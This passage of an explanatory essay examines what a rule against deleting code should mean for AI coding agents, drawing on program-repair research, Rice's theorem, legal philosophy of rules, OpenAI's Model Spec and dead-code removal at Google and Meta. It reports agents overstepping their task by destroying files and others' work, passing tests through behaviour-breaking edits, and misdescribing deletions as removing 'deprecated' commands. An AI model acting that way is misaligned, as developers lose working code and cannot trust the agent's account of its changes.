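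Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, took up this idea and defined a code-removal patch as one that simply removes functionality, by deleting code or by causing the program to skip it. Kali has three operators, or kinds of edit, for doing so. It can remove a piece of code, force a condition so that only one branch ever runs, or add a `return` statement that ends a function early. Each operator can remove the accounting form from `parse_price`:

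| Operator | Edit to `parse_price` | Original lines left | `"(5.00)"` | `"1,200.00"` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an element | delete the four-line `if` block that detects parentheses | 8 of 12 | error | 1200.0 |
| Force a condition | replace that block's condition with `False` | 11 of 12 | error | 1200.0 |
| Add an early return | insert `return float(text)` after the line that removes commas | 12 of 12 | 5.0 | 1200.0 |

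All three versions pass the function's two tests. The early return does the most harm, although it removes no text. The function now returns after stripping the parentheses but before making the number negative, so a refund of 5.00 becomes a charge of 5.00 without raising an error. Change C, which puts the same statement at the top of the function, at least fails visibly.

An agent can also force a condition without removing any of the original text. It could, for example, add `and False` to the end of the existing condition. Ginelli and colleagues describe an example from the programming language PHP in which Kali added a term to an `if` condition in the function `substr_compare` so that the condition could never be true. PHP's developers had fixed the same bug by deleting the whole `if` statement, and the two repaired programs behave identically.

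In a second example, from the Java project pac4j, a Kali-style tool replaced a condition with `false`, which made a method always return `null`. The project's developers deleted the method, which overrode an inherited one, and this again had the same result as the tool's change.

The two criteria disagree about these pairs. By the CanItDelete benchmark's standard, the developers deleted the code and the tools did not, because code behind a false condition is still present. By the behavioural criterion, the developers' changes and the tools' changes do not differ. CanItDelete's standard makes sense for checking whether a model has cleaned up a file, but not for checking whether a program still has a feature. Neither example involved a loss in the narrower sense, however, because the functionality removed was the bug, which therefore did not belong in *W*.

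The operators also can't replace the criterion. Deleting the uncalled function `format_price` uses the first operator but removes no behaviour, so it isn't a code-removal patch under the definition. Change B rewrites the whole function and uses none of the operators, but it gives the same results as the original with the four-line `if` block deleted. Qi and colleagues judged repairs by their effect in this way, and so recognised deletions in patches that looked more complicated.

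### Why no procedure can settle every case

Even after a developer has chosen which inputs and effects to count, no procedure can apply the behavioural criterion correctly to every pair of programs.

The proof starts with the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will finish on given data or run forever. If some procedure always decided this correctly, a programmer could write a program *D* that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would finish when given its own text as data. *D* runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When given its own text, *D* would then finish if and only if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

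Deciding whether a deletion loses behaviour is at least as hard. Take any program `M` and data `w`, and consider these two versions of a function:

```python
def old():
    simulate(M, w)
    print("done")

def new():
    simulate(M, w)
```

Here `simulate` runs `M` on `w` and hides whatever `M` prints. If `M` finishes, the old version prints "done" and the new one does not, so the deletion loses behaviour. If `M` runs forever, neither version prints anything, so the deleted line was dead code. A procedure that could always determine whether the deletion loses behaviour would therefore solve the halting problem.

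Rice's theorem, published by Henry Rice in 1953, extends this to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour, except those that all programs have or that none have. If a program that runs forever without output lacks the property, we can take some program *K* that has it and build a new program that first simulates `M` on `w` and then does what *K* does. The new program has the property only if `M` finishes, so deciding the property would again solve the halting problem. If the program that runs forever does have the property, the same argument works for the property's opposite. "Gives the same results as the old program" and "still accepts `"(5.00)"`" are both properties of this kind.

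Strictly, the theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle one could examine them all, but most programs have far too many for this to be practical.

Under the theorem, finding a loss is still easier than ruling one out. If both versions always finish, trying the inputs one after another will eventually find any loss that exists. If there is no loss and the set of inputs is infinite, the search never ends. A single run on `"(5.00)"` is therefore enough to show that change B loses behaviour, but no number of successful runs would by itself rule out a loss in a rewrite.

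### Proofs within limits

Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding whether any two programs are equivalent, but we can still prove that some pairs are, sometimes easily. In change A, the two copies of `parse_price` have identical text, and the only outside name they use whose meaning could differ between files is `float`. If neither file redefines `float`, the two copies must give the same result for every input. This proof covers only results, not details such as the file name in an error report.

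Another approach is to limit the inputs. There are about 12.2 million texts of up to six characters that consist only of digits, commas, points, minus signs and parentheses. A computer can run both versions of `parse_price` on all of them in minutes, and if the results always match, the versions are equivalent for that set. Change B would fail on a text as short as `"(0)"`. The check doesn't cover longer texts. A version that rejected everything over six characters would pass it and then fail on `"1,200.00"`.

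For some code, a tool can cover a huge set of inputs without running each one. If the code has no loops and works on whole numbers of a fixed size, the tool can translate both versions into a logical formula whose solutions are the inputs on which they differ, then search for a solution. If it proves that there is none, the versions always agree. It could show, for example, that `3 * a + 3 * b` and `3 * (a + b)` give the same whole number, provided that numbers that grow too large wrap round in the usual way. With decimal fractions the proof would fail, because rounding can make the two results differ slightly. The tool can also handle loops if it limits how many times each may repeat, but then the proof holds only for inputs that stay within the limit.

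A third approach is to restrict the kind of change. A refactoring tool checks conditions under which an edit is safe, instead of comparing two finished programs. According to AlOmar and colleagues, Opdyke listed seven properties for such checks. Most are simple, such as requiring that no two classes share a name or that a redefined function accept compatible inputs. The seventh requires references and operations to keep an equivalent meaning, which restates the original problem. In practice a tool has to replace it with a stricter condition that it can check, so it will reject some harmless edits.

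The guarantee also holds only if the tool checks every necessary condition, and Gheyi and colleagues note that many refactoring tools check only some of them. Rope gave no warning when it removed `extend` from `WordList`. A rule against removing a method that overrides an inherited one would have prevented the removal.

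## What a rule against deleting code is meant to protect

On a third view, a developer who writes "do not delete code" is usually worried about losing something in particular, and a change breaks the rule if it destroys that thing. The textual and behavioural criteria, missing lines and changed results, are only evidence that this may have happened. To judge whether deleting the uncalled function `format_price` breaks the rule, we would need to know why the developer wrote the rule.

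### What users wanted kept

Complaints about agents are a good guide to what developers want to keep, because developers complain after they lose it. In *AI replaces entire file instead of editing it*, HEMgreen (2026) told the makers of the Cursor editor that an agent had cut a project's Makefile from about 110 lines to about 31. A Makefile lists named commands, or targets, so that typing `make deploy`, for example, runs all the steps of a release. The agent was supposed to add some targets for updating databases. Instead, it replaced the file with one that contained little else, dropping the targets for releasing the program, running its tests and starting a local data store. The agent wrote in its commit message that it had removed "deprecated" commands, but people were still using them and the user had not asked for their removal.

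HEMgreen wanted the agent to read the existing file, put the new targets alongside the old ones, and remove a working target only on request. An agent could meet those demands and still reword half the lines in the file.

A rule against deleting code is also meant to protect more than what the project can do. Most of the lost targets were short names for longer commands, which still worked. But people had lost the names that the project's documentation told them to use.

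In *Agent deletes existing code while making small edits*, erdem_inaga, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, described asking for a few added lines and getting a diff that removed large sections of the file. The complaint is partly about losing working code and partly about the diff, which the user called "unsafe to accept". Even if the program didn't need any of the removed sections, someone would have had to read them all to find out. Two complaints are too few to establish how often agents do this, but they do show that users want more than one thing from a rule against deleting code.

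### Six things a developer may want to protect

The most obvious thing the rule protects is a feature that people use, such as `make deploy`. A line count shows the loss if the agent deletes the feature's code, but not if the agent only disables it. A test suite detects the loss only if some test uses the feature, and many suites never test the Makefile. In HEMgreen's project, `make test` was one of the targets that disappeared.

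Some code handles an edge case that the developers discovered only after it caused a fault. Suppose the shop once charged a customer twice because its bank had sent the same payment notice twice, and a developer then added two lines that ignore repeated notices. If an agent deletes those lines, nothing goes wrong until the bank next repeats a notice, perhaps months later. The deletion barely changes the line count, and a test will catch it only if the developer wrote one when fixing the original fault.

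A developer may also want to keep code that does nothing yet. If the shop plans to print price lists next month, `format_price` is work already done. Deleting it removes eight lines, which a line count detects, but every test still passes. An agent also can't tell from the code alone whether the shop still plans to use the function.

Comments can record reasons that appear nowhere else, like the note on the accounting form in `parse_price`. Tests of the program's results can't detect that a comment was deleted. A count of deleted lines includes deleted comments, but it also includes comments that were only reworded.

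Another person's unfinished work is harder to protect, because destroying it can improve both measures. Say a colleague has half-written a new refund function and has not committed it. An agent working in the same folder finds that this code makes a test fail, and resets the file to the last committed version. The test now passes, and a diff against the last commit shows no removed lines, since Git never recorded the colleague's work.

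Finally, a developer may want changes that are easy to review and undo. A gross line count is a fair measure of this, at least if the developer looks at it file by file, but test results don't measure it. The cut to HEMgreen's Makefile was easy to miss in a commit that changed about 62 files, mostly for unrelated work.

### What version history can restore

Git keeps old versions of code, but it can only restore text that someone has committed, so it can't restore the colleague's refund function. It also normally stores a project's history in a folder inside the project. An agent that deletes the whole project therefore deletes the history too, and recovering it requires a copy elsewhere.

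Someone also has to notice that code is missing before they can restore it from the history. The two lines that ignored repeated payment notices will still be there, but nobody will have a reason to look for them until the shop charges another customer twice.

Even after someone notices, undoing the change can take some work. In HEMgreen's project, restoring the old Makefile would have removed useful new targets, so someone had to recover the old text and merge the two versions by hand.

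### Over- and under-inclusive rules

If a rule against deleting code stands in for its purpose, it will sometimes do so poorly. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that a rule is a generalisation with a justification behind it, and that the two rarely match perfectly. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive because it also stops some responsible fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive.

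Here is how a ban on removing lines compares with three possible purposes for the changes to the billing program:

| Change | Ban on removing lines | Keep the program working | Keep code for planned features | Keep changes easy to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: merge two identical copies | broken | met | met | met |
| B: rewrite without the accounting form | broken | not met | met | not met |
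| C: return early, keep every line | obeyed | not met | met | met |
| D: delete an uncalled helper | broken | met | not met, if the feature is still planned | met |

If the rule is meant to keep the program working, it forbids change A even though that change is harmless. It also allows change C, because C deletes nothing, although C does more damage than any of the other changes.

A ban on removing behaviour would get both of these right, but it would also allow an agent to delete `format_price` a week before the shop needs it, or to remove the comment about the accounting form. No single test of what counts as deletion will fit all six purposes. A developer who knows which purpose matters can do better by stating it in the rule, for example "keep every command in the Makefile".

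### Vehicles in the park

When a rule's wording and purpose conflict, someone has to decide which one governs. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) examines the best-known argument about this, from 1958. H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. He held that such a rule has a core of clear cases, such as ordinary cars, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, such as bicycles and roller skates.

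Lon Fuller of Harvard replied with an example that seems to belong to the core. Some patriots want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that we can't tell whether the rule applies to it without asking what the rule is for.

Schauer thinks the truck is an awkward example, because one could argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle. Another of Fuller's examples avoids this problem. A station forbids sleeping to stop people from living there, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger is certainly asleep, so redefining "sleeping" doesn't remove the conflict.

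"Delete" also has borderline cases, such as commented-out code, functions that move to another file and lines that an agent rewords. A clearer definition can settle those. Change A is more like the case of the sleeping passenger. The agent removed 13 lines from the refunds file, which is a deletion even if the change is called a "merge". The developer has to decide whether the agent should follow the rule's wording or its purpose.

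Fuller thought that reading rules by their purpose was part of what makes something law. Hart later accepted that a legal system could use purpose to identify a rule's core, but on Schauer's reading he did not think it had to. Hart's position seems better for instructions to a coding agent. The idea of a rule doesn't require the agent to read it by purpose, so the developer should decide whether it does, based on how well the agent can work out purposes.

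### Chesterton's fence

Programmers often discuss this problem in terms of Chesterton's fence. In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser one refuses permission until the first has found out what the fence is for. Chesterton accepted that fences could be removed, but thought that failing to see a use for one was a poor reason to do it.

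The agent that rewrote the Makefile seems to have made the first reformer's mistake. HEMgreen saw no sign that it had checked whether documents or other workflows mentioned the old targets, and suspected it had called them deprecated only because a newer way to do something similar existed. Searching the project's documentation for `make deploy` might have been enough to stop it.

Change B fails Chesterton's test too, since a comment in the function explains what the parentheses mean. Change D is less clear. An agent could learn from the project's history that a developer wrote `format_price` for a feature that was never added. That explains why the function exists, but the agent also needs to know whether the shop still wants the feature, and probably only a person can answer that.

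The principle should be loosened somewhat for software, where a lot of code has no good reason to exist. The second copy of `parse_price` may be there only because someone was in a hurry. If an agent had to find a sound purpose for code before removing it, accidental code would be the hardest kind to remove. It makes more sense to have the agent explain how the code got there, and to accept "somebody pasted it twice" as an answer.

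### The literalist reply

This depends on the agent judging the purpose correctly. A purpose-based rule would probably not have protected HEMgreen's Makefile, because an agent that believes some commands are obsolete will also believe that removing them does no harm. It could delete them and think it had respected the rule's purpose.

Schauer gives the legal version of this objection. A rule's wording sometimes leads to a bad result, and we accept that result so that judges and police officers can't rewrite the rule whenever they think, perhaps wrongly, that they know better. A rule against deleting code may be worth having for the same reason, even if it occasionally blocks a harmless merge.

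One possible compromise is what Schauer calls rule-sensitive particularism. The decision-maker does what seems best in each case, but counts the value of having a rule as one consideration. This would make an agent more reluctant to delete code, but it would not help much against a confident mistake, because the agent still decides when to override the rule.

It also matters whether the agent uses the purpose to narrow the rule or to widen it. Schauer suggests that an official who lets the guide dog in seems to claim less power than one who extends the sign to bears, though he notes that this depends on which errors we fear more. I think the opposite is true for a coding agent, because it is applying the rule to itself. When it narrows the rule to permit change A, it gives itself more freedom, and the developer can lose working code if it is wrong. A mistake in widening the rule to cover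 change C leads only to a question or a short delay. An agent can therefore safely use the purpose to identify more things it should not do, but it should ask before using the purpose to excuse a deletion.

Asking has a cost as well. Let *p* be the chance that a deletion destroys something the developer wants, *L* the cost of that loss and *c* the cost of a question. If the developer always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when

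$$pL > c$$

Suppose a loss takes three hours to find and repair, and a question takes two minutes to answer. Asking then saves time on average whenever *p*, the probability of a loss if the agent doesn't ask, is above 2/180, or about 1.1%. But an agent that has misjudged the purpose of some code will also underestimate *p*, so the developer should decide in advance which kinds of edit require a question.

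Requiring confirmation for every removed line would be a bad choice, since a line diff shows every edited line as a removal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, points out that constant requests for confirmation can teach people to approve everything. HEMgreen makes the more practical suggestion that the agent should warn the user before it deletes any existing target, and list the removed and added targets before it replaces a whole file. The same rule could cover functions and files. It should also cover code that the agent disables, or the agent could make change C without asking the user.

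### Published guidelines

The 2025 version of OpenAI's guidelines for its own models set firm limits but also told the models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. They were to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to consider a backup or trial run before a step they could not undo. The examples of side effects included deleting files on a user's computer, but not removing lines within a file.

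The limits come from what OpenAI calls the scope of autonomy, the goals and side effects that the user has agreed to. A model had to stay within this scope even when going beyond it seemed to be in the user's interest. If the task needed more, the model had to ask. By that standard, a request to add targets to a Makefile would not normally authorise an agent to remove others.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage that accepts part of both sides of the argument. According to the passage, a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases that people did not anticipate, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. The model should raise what it has noticed and leave the decision to the person. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT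 comprenne vos intentions*, a model still must not exceed the limits it has agreed with the user, even for the user's benefit.

Mowshowitz reports that the revision also added a note against getting round a prohibition by indirect action. The note would plausibly cover an agent that is forbidden to delete some code and instead disables it by putting a `return` statement above it. The revision moved the guidance on side effects from the root level, which users cannot override, to the user level, so they can now override it explicitly. A developer can therefore give an agent permission to delete freely, but the agent should not infer that permission from silence.

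Models do not always meet these aims. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not fully reflect the new guidelines. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had earlier deleted users' files in a handful of cases when it had full access to their computers. While trying to change a setting for temporary files, it could wipe the user's entire home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake, and a ban on deletion might not have prevented it, since the model did not mean to delete those files. But OpenAI's safety report on the model also describes a different problem, which a duty to ask is supposed to prevent. The model may look for another way to finish a task and take a destructive step without checking with the user. After the deletions, OpenAI added safeguards and began steering users towards settings that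 give the model less access.

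## Changes that remove lines and keep behaviour

A ban on removing lines also forbids harmless changes such as A. How much this matters depends on how often such changes come up and how easily a developer or an agent can tell them from harmful ones.

### Ways to shorten a program

Developers have several standard ways to shorten a program without changing what it does. Each works only if a certain condition holds, and the diff doesn't show whether it does.

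| Edit | Lines that go | Behaviour survives if |
|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates | every copy but one | the copies give the same result for every input their callers pass |
| Inline a variable or function | its definition | the code gives the same value, with the same side effects, in its new place |
| Call a library function | the hand-written version | the two agree on every permitted input, including those that cause errors |
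| Remove an obsolete path | a branch and anything only it used | no permitted input, setting or stored data can still lead there |

Copies of the same code can come to behave differently. Suppose someone had changed the refunds copy of `parse_price` to accept `"5.00 CR"`, one supplier's way of writing a credit. An agent that merged the copies because they looked alike could easily keep one that doesn't accept this format.

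Inlining a variable can change behaviour if the value of its expression changes between the definition and the use. The billing program might store a basket's total in `before`, apply a discount, and then calculate the saving as `before - basket.total()`. Replacing `before` with the call that produced it, `basket.total()`, removes a line but makes every saving zero.

A code path that nothing new uses may look obsolete but still be needed. For example, a shop that stopped selling gift vouchers years ago may still need the code that redeems them, because customers may have vouchers that never expire.

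Library calls can fail in a way that is especially hard to notice. Suppose the shop gives one loyalty point for each pound spent and rounds halves up:

```python
def loyalty_points(pounds):
    whole = int(pounds)
    if pounds - whole >= 0.5:
        whole = whole + 1
    return whole
```

Python has its own rounding function, so an agent replaces the four lines of the body with one:

```python
def loyalty_points(pounds):
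    return round(pounds)
```

Both versions give 3 points for £3.20 and 4 points for £3.50 and £3.80, so a developer who tested only one exact half might be satisfied. But `round` takes an exact half to the nearest even number, so a customer who spends £4.50 now gets 4 points instead of 5. The program raises no error, and few customers would notice one missing point.

Other failures are much easier to catch. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's patch to the Java library jackson-databind. The agent needed to add a three-parameter version of a method alongside the existing two-parameter one, but it added the third parameter to the existing method, which removed the old version. Java's rules required the old version, so the patch failed to compile. Python has no such check, so a similar mistake would show up only when something called the method with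 two arguments.

### Recognising a harmless change

A developer could try to automate the decision by allowing a deletion whenever a tool recognises it as part of a known refactoring. In *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?*, Someya, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a change such a tool can recognise as refactoring. They took 100 pairs of Java methods from a collection in which both methods of a pair return the same output for any given input but may work quite differently inside.

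The researchers ran a detector called RefactoringMiner on each pair, applied the refactorings it found to one method, and measured how much of the difference from the other method had gone:

$$\text{Sim} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta(\text{Mid}, \text{Right})|}{|\Delta(\text{Left}, \text{Right})|}$$

*Left* and *Right* are the original methods, and *Mid* is *Left* after the refactorings. Each |Δ| is the number of tokens added and deleted between two versions. If *Left* and *Right* differ by 40 tokens and the refactorings reduce the difference to 10, *Sim* is 0.75.

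A single pass of the detector accounted for 20.0% of the difference on average. The researchers then matched method and parameter names by hand and ran the detector repeatedly, which raised the average to 33.9%. Even then, the detector fully accounted for the difference in only two of the 100 pairs.

Much of the shortfall came from the detector's limited list of refactorings. One of the researchers studied the remaining differences and catalogued 67 more behaviour-preserving edits, such as swapping the two branches of a condition or removing dead code. The researchers had to find these edits by hand. With them included, the average rose to 77.5%, and 53 pairs were fully explained.

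With the existing detector, a rule that allowed only fully explained changes would therefore have blocked 98 of these 100 harmless rewrites. This figure probably overstates the problem for everyday edits, because many of the paired methods differ more than two successive versions of one function would. The study also covers only single methods, and one person judged which of the extra edits were safe.

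Whether some of the catalogue's edits keep behaviour also depends on how equivalence is defined. For example, some swap `StringBuffer` and `StringBuilder`, two Java classes for assembling text. Both produce the same text, but only `StringBuffer` protects its contents when several tasks use it at once. Replacing it with `StringBuilder` is safe in a program that runs one task at a time, but may corrupt data in a program that runs several at once.

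A change that a tool recognises as a refactoring can still alter behaviour. RefactoringMiner lists the removal of a parameter as a refactoring, but Someya and colleagues left it out because on its own it does not preserve behaviour. Tian and colleagues found that RefactoringMiner had wrongly reported 1,122 refactorings in two agent patches that rolled the whole jackson-databind project back to earlier versions. Of these, 653 removed the annotation that marks a method as a test. Tools that certify a refactoring as pure, meaning it contains no other change, have to meet a stricter standard.

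### Refactoring inside other work

Coding agents often refactor without saying so in the commit message. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits that agents made to Java files in 1,613 open-source projects. RefactoringMiner detected 51,412 refactorings in these commits, of which 18,801 (36.6%) were in commits whose messages did not mention refactoring.

The true share is probably higher, because the researchers searched messages for a standard list of words that includes any word starting with "add", "fix" or "chang". A commit message such as "Add export button" would therefore count as announcing a refactoring.

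The unannounced refactorings were also concentrated in fairly few commits. The totals imply that 1,882 commits contained all 18,801 of them, an average of about ten each, compared with about eight in the commits that announced refactoring. A few very large commits may have raised these averages. The agent Codex made 89.3% of all the commits, so the results are weak evidence about other agents.

These figures cover all refactoring, much of which does not shorten a program. In commits that announced refactoring, the most common kind was renaming a variable, at 7.6%. But even a renaming shows up as removed lines in the diff, and if the commit message is about an export button, a developer can't tell from it whether the agent tidied the code or removed functionality.

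Developers mix refactoring into other work even more often than agents do. Tian and colleagues compared developers' and agents' patches for 128 Java issues that asked for fixes, features or improvements rather than refactoring. They found refactoring in 36.7% of the developers' patches and 21.4% of the 3,691 agent patches. The developers averaged 1.75 refactorings per patch and the agents 0.66. The agents used older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and newer ones may behave differently.

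Individual cases can be far from the average of 0.66. In the balatro-rs project, the agent changed 16,881 lines across 89 files in response to an issue that called for removing three lines of dead code. The project's developers compared the effect to a "buffer overflow", a serious kind of security fault.

A ban on deletion would have been useless here, because the task was to delete something. A limit on the size of the change would have worked much better. Most of the 16,881 lines may have made no difference to what the program did, but nobody could have confirmed that in a reasonable time.

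In their main comparison, Tian and colleagues also found that patches with unrequested refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling than patches without it, after controlling for factors such as issue difficulty, model and patch size. They found no clear difference in how often the patches resolved the issue.

By contrast, patches with a refactoring that removed something, such as a parameter or an annotation, had 2.5 times the odds of compiling and 4.6 times the odds of resolving the issue. Only 114 patches contained such a removal, and the agents that made them may have understood the problem better. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that removing things is the most dangerous part of refactoring.

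### Deletions that developers want

Some refactoring tasks are incomplete until the old code is removed. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for coding agents that includes 70 refactoring tasks. To pass, an agent must keep the program's tests passing and meet a list of requirements checked by a language model. One group of requirements, Artifact Cleanup, covers the full removal of old definitions, helper functions and unused imports.

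In a task from k6, a tool for testing how systems handle heavy traffic, the agent was instructed to replace a two-step process with a single new method and to remove the old method `SetMain` and two fields that stored its data. Claude Opus 4.7 did so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left all the old code in place, which violated the instructions. Its attempt also failed a test, but because of a fault in the new method. An agent that obeyed a literal ban on deletion would have had to leave the same old code in place.

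If the benchmark had used only tests, each model would have passed 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks. Under the full requirements, the best result was 48.6%, from Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. Leftover code explains only part of the gap, because the requirements also include others, such as whether the agent removed duplication as asked.

Maintainers of real projects also seem to favour changes that take old code away. *Merged, Not Measured* examined 1,105 performance fixes from agents that maintainers had either merged or rejected, and calculated the share of changed lines that each fix deleted:

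$$d = \frac{L_{\text{del}}}{L_{\text{add}} + L_{\text{del}}}$$

The share was 0.26 for merged fixes and 0.15 for rejected ones. It was also higher for merged fixes within each of the three agents with the most fixes, Copilot, Codex and Devin. Of the 74 projects with both merged and rejected fixes, 50 had a higher share among the merged ones.

The preference is probably for replacing old code over building something new around it, rather than for shorter programs. A fix with a deletion share of 0.26 still adds nearly three lines for each one it deletes, and a fix that replaces every line it touches, leaving the program the same length, has a share of 0.5. A language model compared 40 pairs of fixes, each pair from the same project and agent, without being told which fix had been merged. It judged that the rejected fix added more machinery, such as caches and helper modules, in 25 pairs, and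 that the merged fix added more in nine.

In the study, a project's past treatment of agents' work was a stronger predictor of whether a maintainer accepted a fix than the number of lines the fix deleted. The study does not establish that deleting more lines causes acceptance. A merge is poor evidence that a fix preserved behaviour. When the researchers re-ran 30 merged fixes, 14 changed what the program did on inputs that the tests had not covered.

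### Live code that looks dead

Deleting dead code is harder than it should be because someone first has to establish that it is dead. For a function, that means ruling out every possible caller, including those a search won't find.

Reflection can hide a caller. Suppose the billing program exports orders in a format that each customer chooses:

```python
exporter = getattr(exports, "export_" + settings["format"])
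exporter(order)
```

Here the program builds the function's name as it runs and uses `getattr` to look it up. If a customer's settings contain `csv`, the program calls `export_csv`, but that full name appears in the code only where the function is defined, so a search for it would find no callers. The settings may be on the customer's computer, where neither the agent nor the developer can see them.

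Configuration can have the same effect as reflection. A developer may switch a feature off in the standard settings, so its branch never runs in tests or on the developer's machine, even though one customer has the feature switched on.

Code that runs on a rare schedule can look dead even in good records of actual use. Suppose the shop runs a stocktaking program once a year, and an agent checks the last 90 days of logs on a random date. The chance that those logs include the annual run is 90/365, or about 25%, so the program would look dead about three times out of four. A full year of logs would include the annual run, but could still miss code that handles 29 February or restores the shop's data after a disk fails.

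### Automatic removal at Google and Meta

Google and Meta automatically delete dead code on a very large scale, so their methods give some idea of how much evidence a safe deletion needs. Norman (2023), on Google's testing blog, describes Sensenmann, a system that looks for unused programs and libraries. It starts with the build system's dependency records and proposes deleting any library that no program includes.

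Those records can't show whether anyone still uses the programs themselves, so Google logs each run of its internal programs. If one has not run for a long time, Sensenmann proposes deleting it along with any libraries that only it uses. In Norman's example, the program had not run for more than a year.

Sensenmann, Google's system for deleting dead code, treats a library and its test as a unit and deletes both if nothing else uses the library. It does not count test runs as use because Google's testing system runs every test automatically. If they counted, any library with a test would always appear to be in use. A coding agent that is not allowed to delete tests could not delete both, and would have to keep tests for code that has been deleted or should be.

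Matching a test to its library can require guesswork. A test that depends on two libraries may check both, or it may check one and use the other as a tool, and the dependency records look the same in both cases. Sensenmann usually picks the library whose name is most similar to the test's.

Engineers review each proposed deletion and can add code to a list of exceptions. The list is necessary because some programs exist only as examples for other programmers to read, and some run where Google gets no logs. Norman reports that Sensenmann submits more than 1,000 deletion changes a week and has removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code.

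Meta's system, SCARF, works in finer detail and can remove a single unused variable. According to Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023), SCARF combines a map of the references between pieces of code with logs of what people use. References alone can make dead code look live or live code look dead. For example, a web program might contain a table that connects the address `/photos/` to the code for a photo page. That reference makes the code look live, but if the logs contain no requests for the address, SCARF can delete both the table entry and the code.

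SCARF also searches for the names of code and data as plain text, in case a program builds a call from a string, as in the export example. Some matches can be coincidences, so SCARF leaves some dead code in place. Meta accepts this because it considers wrong deletions a more serious error. The search would still miss `export_csv` if the two halves of its name never appeared together, although records of actual calls could show that it is used.

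Even with all this evidence, SCARF makes mistakes. Engineers catch some of them in review, and Meta uses those mistakes to improve the analysis, but some wrong deletions have reached the live product. Meta does not say how often this happens. It still trusts SCARF enough in some programming languages to let it merge deletions without human review.

Meta's accounts of how much code SCARF has deleted conflict. *Automating dead code cleanup* reports more than 100 million lines deleted in over 370,000 change requests over five years, an average of about 270 lines per request. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) also gives a total of over 100 million lines in five years. But the abstract of a conference paper, *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023), reports over 104 million lines deleted "in the last year alone". The five-year figure seems safer because two accounts give it. Either figure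 would make SCARF a very large exception to any general rule against deleting code.

A coding agent in a small project usually has much less evidence about whether code is used. It can search the files and run the tests, but it may have no record of what users run. For `format_price`, the only evidence would be a search that finds no callers. It makes sense for the agent to report what it searched and ask about outside callers, instead of treating that result as proof that the function is unused.

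### Knight Capital

Leaving doubtful code in place is often less harmful than wrongly deleting it, but not always. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a server ran code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated Knight Capital, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight's system for sending orders to the market contained an old function called Power Peg, which split a customer's order into smaller ones. A counter stopped the function once the whole order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the system, where other code could still call it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to a different part of the system and did not check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

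In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, reusing the flag (an on-off setting) that had once activated it. This would have been safe if Knight had deleted Power Peg from all eight servers, as it intended. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them, and nobody checked.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders that it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

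The unused code was only one of several causes of the loss. Knight could also have avoided it by choosing a new flag, checking all eight servers, or setting an automatic limit on trading. But if Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the eighth server would have had no old function to start. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking controls to stop code it no longer meant to use from being activated.

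The flag could still reach Power Peg, so it was not dead code in the strict sense. An agent that looked only at references would have had good reason to call it live, but records of use would have shown that nobody had needed it for nine years. Although its text had stayed in place, the function had been broken since 2005, and nobody found out until it ran.

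## Changes that keep the text and remove behaviour

A program can lose behaviour while its text stays the same length or grows, as with Knight's Power Peg function. This usually happens when someone rewrites code and leaves out a case, adds something that stops the old code from running, or changes whatever called it.

### Rewrites of the same length

Change B replaced `parse_price` with a version of the same length that can't read `"(5.00)"`. Without the seven lines that handle the accounting form, the original function looks like this:

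```python
def parse_price(text):
    text = text.strip()
    text = text.replace(",", "")
    value = float(text)
    return value
```

These five lines give the same result as change B for every text. Change B takes twelve lines only because it handles the characters one at a time and has more comments. If the agent had written the short version, the net count would have been -7, and a developer watching for the program to shrink would have noticed. With change B the net count is zero, and a few extra input checks would have made it positive. The net count therefore depends partly on how wordy the replacement is, which is unrelated to what it leaves out.

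Reading the diff isn't much easier, because a reviewer has to work out what the twelve removed lines and the twelve added ones do, then compare the two versions. The new version also looks carefully written, with type annotations and an example price in a comment, and has no sign of a missing case.

Change B does at least raise an error when it meets parentheses. Suppose the agent also wants to accept prices with a currency sign, so it makes the loop skip everything except digits and decimal points:

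```diff
-        if character == ",":
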